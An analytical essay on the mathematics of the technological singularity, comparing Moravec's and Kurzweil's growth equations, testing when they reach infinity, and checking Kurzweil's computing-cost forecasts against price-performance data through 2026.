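Vinge's 1993 essay described a runaway but gave no equation for it. Moravec supplied equations in February 1999 and discussed the question with Vinge and Kurzweil in an exchange published in 2003. He was surprised by how easily the equations produced infinity. In them, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time if its growth rate is proportional to its square instead of its size.

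In a reply that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said that any power above 1 was "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds". He also found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He proposed a slightly weaker feedback that gives double exponential growth and that he thought the data already supported. The question mattered less to Vinge, who had agreed the year before that his singularity did not require anything to become infinite.

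### Moravec's models

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers. He assumed that V = e^W, so each unit of knowledge added multiplies speed by the same factor. For example, a better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a simpler processor might get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together, these three improvements would make computers eight times as fast.

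The results depend on who does the research:

- **People alone** add to knowledge at a steady pace, so dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = e^t, which is Moore's law.
- **Computers alone** add to knowledge in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and counts up to zero. Speed becomes infinite at t = 0. Since V = e^W, this model also implies dV/dt = V², the hyperbolic law.
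- **People and computers together** give dW/dt = 1 + V, which Moravec considered the most realistic case. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0.

In the combined model, computer speed reaches infinity with little warning. Suppose that people alone would double computer speed every two years. When computers contribute 1% as much as people, progress is only 1% faster than with people alone, but infinity is 13.3 years away. At a 10% contribution, it is 6.9 years away. Once computers contribute as much as people, it is two years away, exactly one doubling time at the original rate.

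Moravec called the assumption V = e^W "surely too optimistic" because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more computation. He tried weaker assumptions, but V and W still reached infinity in a finite time even when V grew only as e raised to the fourth root of W. Growth became exponential only when V was proportional to W.

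Moravec also considered V = W², which holds if each computer's speed and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge. With people still contributing, dW/dt = 1 + W², so W = tan t, which again becomes infinite in finite time, at t = π/2, or about 1.57. The boundary between growth that becomes infinite in finite time and growth that does not therefore had to lie between V = W and V = W², where he found the equations hard to solve. He guessed that growth just short of the boundary would be too fast to compute.

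### Where infinity begins

Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved the equations in between. W becomes infinite in finite time even if dW/dt is W raised to an exponent only slightly above 1. If W starts at 1 and dW/dt = W^((n+1)/n), the infinity comes at t = n, so an exponent of 1.01 puts it at t = 100.

Moravec then tried a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of W. The equation dW/dt = W(1 + ln W) gives double exponential growth, which does not reach infinity in finite time. His guess about uncomputable growth was therefore wrong. If the factor 1 + ln W is squared, W becomes infinite at t = 1.

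One test covers all these cases. If dW/dt = f(W), a small increase dW takes a time of dW/f(W). Adding up these times from the starting value W₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

T = ∫ dW/f(W), from W₀ to ∞

W reaches infinity in finite time exactly when this integral is finite, provided f(W) stays above zero. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Mathematicians call it the Osgood condition, the name used in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which applies it to self-improving AI.

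The table applies the test to five laws, with W starting at 1.

| f(W) | Time to reach W | Time to reach a million | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | ln W | 13.8 | never |
| W^1.01 | 100(1 − W^(−0.01)) | 12.9 | 100 |
| W(1 + ln W) | ln(1 + ln W) | 2.7 | never |
| W(1 + ln W)² | 1 − 1/(1 + ln W) | 0.93 | 1 |
| W² | 1 − 1/W | 1.00 | 1 |

Whether a law reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it grows over any range that matters. The double exponential never reaches infinity, but the law with exponent 1.01, which does, takes almost five times as long to reach a million.

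The test also depends on how f behaves at arbitrarily large values of W. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an infinity unless one assumes a particular form for the equation. His example is a system whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30%. If that pattern continued, the system would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity.

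### The law in words

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has three parts. One is feedback in which the methods from one stage of evolution help create the next. The other two concern what happens when a method reaches its limits and how much people spend on finding a better one.

A paradigm, in Kurzweil's use, is a particular method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. In his 2004 statement of the law, Kurzweil says growth continues beyond that point because pressure for a replacement builds as a paradigm matures, and research money goes into creating one. By the time the old method reaches its limit, the new one is usually already used in a niche. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes during the 1950s until they could not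 make them smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then, transistors had a strong market in portable radios.

Kurzweil counted five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. Moore's law describes only the fifth, so its end would not by itself refute the law of accelerating returns.

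A series of S-curves doesn't have to add up to an exponential. Suppose each paradigm multiplies computing speed by 1,000. If every paradigm lasts 20 years, the overall trend is exponential. But if the first lasts 20 years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 40 years, and there is an infinity point. The law of accelerating returns therefore needs a separate claim about timing. Kurzweil claims that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles about every decade. That rate is finite at every date, so it doesn't produce an infinity point.

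In 2001, Kurzweil concluded from this doubling that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He appears to have counted each decade at the rate reached by its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. The difference hardly matters to his argument, because either method gives about a thousand times as much progress for the twenty-first century as for the twentieth.

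The last part of the law is the extra spending a technology attracts as it becomes more cost-effective. Computing in the 1940s consisted of a handful of projects, but by 2005 the industry's revenue had passed a trillion dollars a year.

### The law in equations

Kurzweil derived the growth law in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). In the appendix, V is computing power per unit of cost and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil starts with two assumptions:

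V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In this model, computing power is proportional to knowledge (W), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Combining the two relationships gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where c₁ and c₂ are the constants of proportionality. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially at the rate c₁c₂.

This gives a constant doubling time, whereas Kurzweil's data showed doubling times getting shorter. He therefore added the resources devoted to computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially:

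N = c₃e^(c₄t)

New knowledge now depends on the amount of computing in use as well as its power, so dW/dt = c₂NV. Substituting for N and V gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is everything that multiplies W on the right-hand side, and it rises exponentially. Adding up the growth over time gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

where exp means e raised to the power in brackets. This is a double exponential.

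The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but misstates the solution. Its final formula simplifies to e raised to a constant times t², so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, as in Ord's example, whereas Kurzweil intended it to rise exponentially.

In this derivation, all the acceleration comes from rising expenditure. If N stopped growing, W would go back to growing exponentially, at the rate it had reached by then.

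### Why Kurzweil rejected infinity

Kurzweil knew that similar equations reach infinity, and the appendix includes several. One is dW/dt = C^W, where C is above 1. If C = e, this is Moravec's model in which computers do all the research. Kurzweil notes that "even the modest" dW/dt = W² has a singularity, as does the equation with any other power of W above 1.

He rejects these equations because matter and energy appear to be limited, so knowledge could hardly become infinite, and because a double exponential fits the trends up to 2005.

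The argument from finite resources does not favour the double exponential, because that curve also outgrows the physical world. Kurzweil fitted the following formula to computing in the twentieth century:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil puts the peak potential of a one-kilogram computer at about 10^42 calculations per second, and that of the whole universe at about 10^90. According to the formula, $1,000 would buy the first amount in 2078 and the second in about 2131. He accepted in 2001 that physical limits would become an issue within a couple of centuries. But if both kinds of equation must eventually fail, finite resources are no reason to prefer one for the years before that. The choice has to rest on the data, but the early parts of the two curves are almost identical.

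Kurzweil also offered a theoretical reason for the double exponential, based on the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that a network of n users has a value proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too high, because doubling the size of the internet makes it more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. He argued that the value to each user is proportional to log n, so the value to all n users is proportional to n log n. Adding a term of this form to the growth of knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, which is Moravec's equation for a double exponential.

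The conclusion depends on a difference too small to detect by studying how much people value the internet. When a network grows from a million users to a billion, log n rises by a factor of 1.5 and n^0.06 by a factor of 1.51. Yet if the value to each user follows n^0.06, the total value is proportional to n^1.06, and a growth law of that form reaches infinity in a finite time.

Ord arrived at the W ln W form independently. If W is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows as the logarithm of W because researchers learn a little from one another, their total contribution grows as W ln W. Ord finds this plausible but thinks it could easily fail, for instance if researchers duplicated each other's work or used up the easy ideas.

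He gives a better reason to expect growth of this kind, which is that design happens in steps, because a new chip cannot help design its successor until someone has built it. The hyperbolic law dW/dt = 0.1W² takes W from 1 to infinity in ten years. If W instead rises by 0.1W² once a year, it reaches only 6.1 after ten years, but passes 16,000 in year 15 and 26 million in year 16. Eventually each value is about a tenth of the square of the one before, which is double exponential growth. So a feedback strong enough to cause an infinity point gives a curve like Kurzweil's if the design cycle has a fixed length. Kurzweil did not make this argument, but it supports his conclusion better than the one about networks does.

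In the epilogue, Kurzweil allows one speculative exception to his view that the Singularity stays finite. If a future civilisation could create and colonise other universes, its intelligence might eventually exceed any finite level, which he compares to a mathematical singularity. The comparison is loose, because ordinary exponential growth also does this eventually, whereas a curve with a finite-time singularity does it before a fixed date.

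One of Kurzweil's own graphs also seems to suggest an infinity point, but only because it measures every date backward from the present. It plots the time from each milestone of evolution and technology to the next against the number of years before the present, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. Read literally, this means that each gap is roughly a fixed fraction of the time left until the present, so infinitely many milestones would fit in before the date of the graph. The writer Kevin Kelly cited an extension of the line in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the graph shows only that change has accelerated. He added that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult to see past, and that "discussions of infinity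 are not relevant".

### What happens if resources depend on knowledge

Sandberg found a deeper problem in the resource term, N. In Kurzweil's equations, N grows at a fixed rate regardless of the level of knowledge, W. But knowledge makes the economy more productive, and a more productive economy can spend more on computers. Sandberg therefore asked why N should not grow in proportion to W.

Suppose N = c₃W^b, where b measures how strongly resources respond to knowledge. Kurzweil's equation then becomes

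dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃W^(1+b)

If b is above zero, the exponent is above 1 and the model again has an infinity point, though a small b puts it far in the future. Moravec's model with V = W² had already used b = 1, because its number of computers is proportional to knowledge.

Sandberg's claim that "any positive feedback" from W would have this effect is slightly too strong. If N is proportional to 1 + ln W, resources increase with knowledge, but growth is only double exponential.

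Kurzweil's own solution in fact requires exactly this logarithmic relationship. Taking the logarithm of the double exponential above and rearranging gives

N/N₀ = 1 + (c₄/g) ln(W/W₀)

where N₀ is the starting level of resources and g is the starting growth rate of knowledge. Along Kurzweil's curve, each doubling of knowledge goes with the same absolute increase in spending, and so with a smaller and smaller percentage increase. If every doubling of knowledge instead raised spending by even 1%, there would be an infinity point, although a distant one.

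This is a problem for Kurzweil because he agrees with Sandberg when he states the law in words. He says that people devote more resources to a technology because it has become more cost-effective, so N depends on progress and not just on the date. Kurzweil could reply that spending on computers cannot exceed the size of the economy. That limit is a good reason to expect that the infinity won't be reached, but it would also stop N from growing exponentially forever.

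Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, a message to an email list, had raised a broader objection to such models. He argued that anyone can write down equations with or without singularities, and thought the best guide was fifty years of economic research on which equations explain past growth. Economists usually assume that increasing one factor, such as computing power, brings diminishing returns if the others stay fixed, but increasing all of them together may still bring increasing returns. Suppose knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to S^0.6 × M^0.6, where S is the speed of each computer and M is the number of computers. If only S rises in proportion to W, the exponent of W is 0.6 and growth is slower than exponential. If both S and M do, the exponent is 1.2 and there is an infinity point. Hanson therefore asked whether computers would change enough factors at once to produce increasing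 returns.

### The date of 2045

In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, kept by the Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil defines the Singularity partly by its effects, as a future period in which technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. *So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005) also predicts that machine intelligence will have access to its own design and improve itself in ever faster redesign cycles, until people without enhancements cannot keep up. Kurzweil says that reaching this point "will mark the singularity". The mechanism is the same feedback that Good described.

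He sets the date at 2045, but by a different route. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the calculation from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. A year's new computers will therefore perform about 10^26 calculations per second.
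3. All human brains together also perform about 10^26, on Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 for each of ten billion people.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. A year's new computers will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

Kurzweil thinks the change would be profound enough to count as the Singularity when new computers are a billion times as powerful as all human brains, but not when they only equal them, in the early 2030s. AI Impacts objects that the billionfold threshold is unexplained, and that it is unclear why the earlier events would not already be disruptive. The choice of threshold changes the date of the Singularity. By Kurzweil's fitted formula, with spending at a trillion dollars a year, new computers would be a thousand times as powerful as all human brains in 2034, about 24 million times in 2045, and a billion times in 2049.

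The curve also has no special feature at 2045. According to the formula, computing per dollar doubled about every 14 months in 2000 and would double about every 8 months in 2045. That growth is very fast, but it accelerates only modestly over the 45 years and is hardly the "essentially vertical" growth that Kurzweil describes. The publisher's summary of a later book by Kurzweil keeps the date but describes the event differently, stating that by 2045 people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI and become a million times more intelligent.

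The four steps extrapolate the price of hardware, multiply by spending and compare the result with an estimate for the brain. None of them uses Good's feedback. The price trend includes some feedback, since engineers use computers to design computers, but the formula has no term for machines that take over the research. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, but the growth rate in his formula does not jump then.

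In the 2002 *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why the Singularity would not come until the 2040s if superintelligent AI was due in 2029. Kurzweil answered that a machine able to pass for human in conversation would not immediately transform history. People would first need to create many more such machines, the machines would have to develop into true superintelligences, and the technology would have to mature and combine with others, such as nanotechnology.

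That answer is reasonable if progress depends on factories, experiments and institutions. It is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's 2001 essay, in which a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and as fast as today's, make a millennium of progress in a year and use it to become more intelligent. Moravec's combined model reaches infinity one doubling time after computers contribute as much to knowledge as people do. If computers reached that level in 2029 and their speed doubled every year, the infinity point would be in 2030. Kurzweil allowed sixteen years, and his calculation would still give 2045 if human engineers kept hardware on trend and no machine ever designed a better machine.

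## How well the law of accelerating returns fits the record, 2001 to 2026

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, and he made numerical forecasts of this that can now be checked. The law of accelerating returns includes two claims about computing. The weaker claim is that computing per dollar grows exponentially, which a constant doubling time would support. The stronger claim, which distinguishes the law from Moore's law, is that the doubling time keeps shrinking. A doubling time that stayed constant, or that shrank for some decades and then lengthened, would count against the stronger claim.

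### Doubling times up to 2006

The economist William Nordhaus assembled the longest record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He measured 253 devices against a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked several tests together. To check whether errors had accumulated across the links, a colleague timed a modern computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times according to the linked index.

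The table shows Nordhaus's rates as doubling times for computing per dollar and compares them with the formula Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth century.

| Period | Nordhaus's data | Kurzweil's formula, near mid-period |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | over 100 years | 3.0 years (in 1925) |
| 1945–55 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
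| 1985–95 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

In Nordhaus's data, the doubling time lengthened for forty years after the Second World War and then fell to under a year. Progress clearly sped up twice, around 1945 and around 1985, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in between.

The two accounts differ most before 1945. Kurzweil's rate for 1910 to 1950, a doubling every three years, would multiply computing per dollar by about 10,000. Nordhaus estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in four of five events. Nordhaus warns that the early figures may contain large errors. But estimates for the same early machine differ by at most a factor of about three, which is far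 too small to obscure a ten-thousandfold gain. Kurzweil's choice of machines probably explains much of the difference between the accounts.

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the shape of the curve statistically. They used six series, covering the storage, transmission and processing of information and the cost of each. Five begin in the nineteenth century. Each series includes only devices that set a new record, so gaps in the data on ordinary machines do not matter.

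A plain exponential failed in all six cases. Nagy and colleagues then compared three faster-growing curves, using a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra adjustable parameter. Two exponentials joined at a break, which is roughly Nordhaus's account, scored better than a hyperbola in five cases. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. All the differences in score were too small to show which curve was best, and the dates at which the hyperbolas reached infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful.

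Kurzweil was therefore right that a plain exponential did not fit the long record. But the match he reported between the trends and a double exponential is weak evidence for that curve, because a single sharp break and a finite-time singularity fit the trends about equally well. The three curves give very different predictions for the following decades.

### Price-performance since 2005

After 2005, computing per dollar took longer to double. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that it had grown tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century, or doubled every 1.2 years. By 2017, the cheapest hardware was taking 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold, a doubling every three to five years.

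The pace has since recovered, at least for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that the average dollar spent on these chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of 0.9 years for the same period.

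Three years is a short time, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison also gives a doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016. The formula required an improvement of about 770 times over that period.

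Kurzweil's own figures are more favourable but still show a slowdown. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. If the comparison runs to 2023, computing per dollar doubled every 16 months, whereas in 2001 he had reported a doubling every year. His formula called for growth of about 220,000 times.

The same book graphs computing per dollar from 1939 to 2023, which Kurzweil describes as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, so this description supports only the weaker claim. A reader's review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), counts about 52 doublings in 80 years on the graph, or one every 18.4 months.

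*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that Kurzweil's original trend has continued "essentially unabated" from 1900 to 2023, and that doubling times of two or three years are a poor guide to the future. The trend can easily look unbroken on a logarithmic graph, because Kurzweil's curve rises by 21 powers of ten over that period and a hundredfold shortfall at the end takes up less than a tenth of the graph's height.

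### The forecast for 2023

Kurzweil's most precise forecast for this period, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, was that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. He estimated that one human brain has the same capacity.

The forecast's score depends on what counts as a calculation. The database behind Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) records separate speeds for several levels of precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster at lower precision. Eight bits are enough for much of the work in a neural network. They suit the forecast well because Kurzweil said in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onward assumed simple neural-network calculations, at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

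Nvidia's H100 accounted for most spending on AI chips in 2023, at about $30,000 each. By Epoch AI's figures, it performed about 6 × 10^13 eight-bit operations per second for each $1,000, roughly 160 times fewer than Kurzweil forecast. With 16-bit numbers, the shortfall is about 320 times. Both comparisons understate the shortfall because they use the chip's theoretical peak speed and leave out the cost of the server. If Kurzweil meant 2005 dollars, adjusting for inflation narrows the gap by less than a factor of two. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that performance also fell two orders of magnitude short of the forecast on Kurzweil's own data.

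By the end of 2025, the average $1,000 spent on AI chips bought the equivalent of about 1.8 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second. Google's TPU v6e provided about 4.5 × 10^14 per $1,000, but only at the price Google paid its manufacturing partners. If the average keeps rising by 49% a year, it will reach 10^16 in about 2036, thirteen years later than predicted.

According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, Kurzweil's 2024 book also lowers his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^16 to 10^14 calculations per second. On the new estimate, $1,000 did buy about one brain's worth of computing in 2023. The revision may be justified, but it changes only the comparison with the brain. His forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy was still about 100 times too high.

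Kurzweil argued in 2001 that an error of this kind would move his dates by only a few years. The size of the shift depends on the doubling time. Making up a factor of 100 takes 6.6 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and 11 years if it doubles every 1.7 years.

The effect on the 2045 date is much larger. Kurzweil's calculation requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. At 49% growth a year, this would happen in about 2093, or about 2082 if the smaller brain estimate lowers the target a hundredfold. *Halfway to the Singularity* is too pessimistic in calling 10^15 to 10^16 much more likely for 2045. At the same growth rate, $1,000 would buy more than that in the 2030s and about 4 × 10^17 by mid-2045.

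### Cheaper computing and more computing

The world's total computing capacity is growing much faster than computing per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Performance per dollar accounts for 1.49-fold of the yearly growth, and the rest comes from spending, which must be rising by nearly 70% a year. Kurzweil was forecasting what a fixed sum of money would buy, so the 1.49-fold figure is the one to compare with his prediction, although the 2.5-fold figure looks like the pace he predicted.

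Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price data rose from about $4 billion to $60 billion a quarter, after inflation. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold.

These figures help test the last part of the law, in which extra spending speeds up improvement. Spending has risen sharply, but the doubling time has not fallen below a year. This isn't a decisive test, because buying chips is different from paying for research, and research takes years to reach the market. In the short run, heavy demand may slow the fall in prices by letting a leading supplier charge more. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's relatively high margins reduce the performance its customers get per dollar.

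### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil's evidence that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade comes from a chart of turning points in evolution and technology. Sandberg recounts that the forecaster Theodore Modis originally collected these turning points from various sources for a different purpose, to estimate how much each one increased complexity. Modis assumed that the increase was larger when the next turning point followed sooner.

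Modis found that a logistic curve, a type of S-curve, fitted the data best. The present was about halfway up the curve, where change is fastest and about to slow. Kurzweil replotted the data and concluded that change would keep accelerating. In 2006, Modis disputed Kurzweil's method, the independence of the data and the assumption that technological growth is accelerating at all.

The milestones cannot settle this disagreement, because the first half of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. They are also a poor measure of change. Sandberg points out that people know more about recent times, that recent events seem more dramatic, and that an author can unknowingly pick events that fit a pattern.

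For example, suppose that people always remember events from about 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and so on years before their own time. Each gap is half the one before, so a list of these events would show change accelerating toward the year it was written, whether that was 1500 or 2000. Combining several lists does not remove this bias if they were all written at about the same time. Modis's method makes the bias worse, because it treats crowded events as large jumps in complexity. The same bias may explain why his result puts the present at the midpoint of the curve.

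Other lists in Sandberg's survey lead to quite different conclusions. The astronomer Gerald Hawkins used only five data points to derive a series of human "mindsteps" that converges on 2053. D. J. LePoire's curve for discoveries in physics has its midpoint in 1925. Robert Aunger, who studied new ways of controlling energy, found that the time between transitions had stopped shrinking about a century ago.

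### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that faster hardware would not produce a singularity, here meaning Kurzweil's transformation by superhuman AI, without equally rapid advances in software. These advances would require a deep understanding of human thought. But as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and gave it as a reason to expect progress to slow.

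Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had overestimated the complexity of the brain. He argued that the genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, so the brain's initial design cannot contain more than that. Much of the brain also repeats the same patterns of neurons many times.

The small size of the genome is a weak reply, because short instructions can produce something very hard to understand, just as a few lines of code can generate behaviour that nobody can predict without running them. But Allen and Greaves were wrong about what AI would need. The leading systems of 2026 learned their abilities from data, and their designers have neither a full theory of human thought nor a map of the brain. The complexity brake may still slow research on chips and algorithms if each advance takes more work than the last.

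### Outside computing

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the law "applies to all of technology". The 2024 book states it for "information technologies like computing". The narrower version is easier to defend, but only if there is a clear test for what counts as an information technology. In *Expect exponential progress* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2008), Kurzweil classed nanotechnology as an information technology and so expected nanoengineered solar panels to supply energy more cheaply than fossil fuels. Solar power has since become cheap, mostly because conventional silicon panels improved and fell in price.

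Energy has generally improved far more slowly than computing. Nordhaus calculates that the price of electricity fell by 6% a year relative to wages during its first half-century, compared with 47% a year for computing in the six decades after the Second World War.

The law fits genetic sequencing much better. Halfway through the Human Genome Project, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome, but the amount of data was doubling every year, and 1% is fewer than seven doublings from 100%. The 2024 book reports that the cost of sequencing a person's genome has fallen by a factor of about 33,000 since 2005, about three times the gain in computing.

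Medicine as a whole has not improved nearly this fast. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, gives the example of chips that take many more measurements from a drop of blood. Doctors already have more measurements than they can use, so the chips will not transform diagnosis without advances in physiology and other fields. The cost of one input can fall exponentially while the result improves slowly, because something else limits the result.

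Nordmann, a philosopher born in 1956, also doubts that technology as a whole has accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and most vaccines, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. He thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have mattered much less. But a personal list of inventions has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones. The fall in child mortality is better evidence, although it left fewer deaths for later inventions to prevent.

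Nordhaus explains why very rapid progress in computing had little effect on the whole economy for so long. The benefit depends roughly on computers' share of the economy's capital. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. As computing gets cheaper, people also put it to less valuable uses, so a thousand times as much computing is worth less than a thousand times as much. US output per person has grown steadily over two centuries, without the acceleration that Kurzweil describes.

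### Whether it is a law

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that Kurzweil chose examples that fit and left out the many technologies that do not. One trend he did chart in the 2005 book, the rise in microprocessor clock speed (the number of steps a chip performs each second), has since broken down. Nordhaus lists a 3-gigahertz processor on sale in late 2005, and ordinary processors still run at only about 3 to 6 gigahertz. Kurzweil can answer that computing per dollar kept rising because engineers made chips do more calculations at once. That is a good defence of the computing-per-dollar trend, but it also shows how much the law depends on which measure one follows.

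*Appendix L*, a critique of the 2005 book, objects that no exponential lasts. A nuclear chain reaction doubles many times, then stops when it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. The critique also tries to show that Kurzweil's law is absurd by supposing that a century's worth of change takes 14 years, then 7, then 3.5 and so on down to eight hours. But if the halving continued, those periods would add up to 28 years, which describes an infinity point rather than exponential growth. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil claims, the periods are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth still takes 11 months.

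Kurzweil's answer, that a new paradigm takes over, is hard to refute because he does not say how long the transition may take. A supporter could describe both the slump of 1975–85 and the slower growth since 2005 as pauses between paradigms.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional chips would take over. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), which extends his chart, instead describes a shift from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to chips designed for neural networks. These are all integrated circuits, so whether they count as a new paradigm depends on the definition. Paradigm shifts also may not set the pace of progress, since the rapid gains of 1985–95 came from improvements to microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel chip.

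Allen and Greaves objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil replied by comparing it to the laws of thermodynamics, under which a gas behaves predictably even though each of its molecules moves at random. But a gas is predictable because it contains so many molecules that their random movements average out. Computing has had only five or six paradigms, too few for those that arrive early to reliably offset those that arrive late.

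Engineers loosely call a trend a "law" if it has lasted long enough to plan around, as they do with Moore's law. Exponential growth in computing per dollar qualifies, having continued for about eighty years through vacuum tubes, transistors and several generations of chips. But computing per dollar now takes longer to double than it did in the 1990s, so accelerating growth is not a law in this sense.

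## Whether the three ideas imply one another, 2007 to 2024

The slower growth of computing per dollar counts against the law of accelerating returns. Whether it also counts against Good's argument, or against an infinity point, depends on how the three ideas are connected. From 2007 onward, several authors separated ideas that others had combined under the word "singularity", which makes it possible to test each connection separately.

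### Three schools and nine meanings

In 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He placed Kurzweil in the "accelerating change" school, Vinge in the "event horizon" school, and Good and himself in the "intelligence explosion" school. Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

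| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future different in kind | The future after that point is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | The feedback produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it meets physical limits |

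Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, well past the arrival of AI smarter than people. This forecaster assumes that the later period is predictable, which contradicts the strong event horizon, and that chips will keep improving at the pace of human engineers, which contradicts a strong intelligence explosion. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's date of 2045, which relies on the hardware trend continuing unchanged after machines match human intelligence.

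None of the three schools is about infinity. Sandberg included "infinite progress" among the nine meanings in his 2010 survey, but noted that few people, if any, find it plausible. The other eight are accelerating change, technology that improves technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a limit on prediction, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by complexity, and the point at which growth begins to slow.

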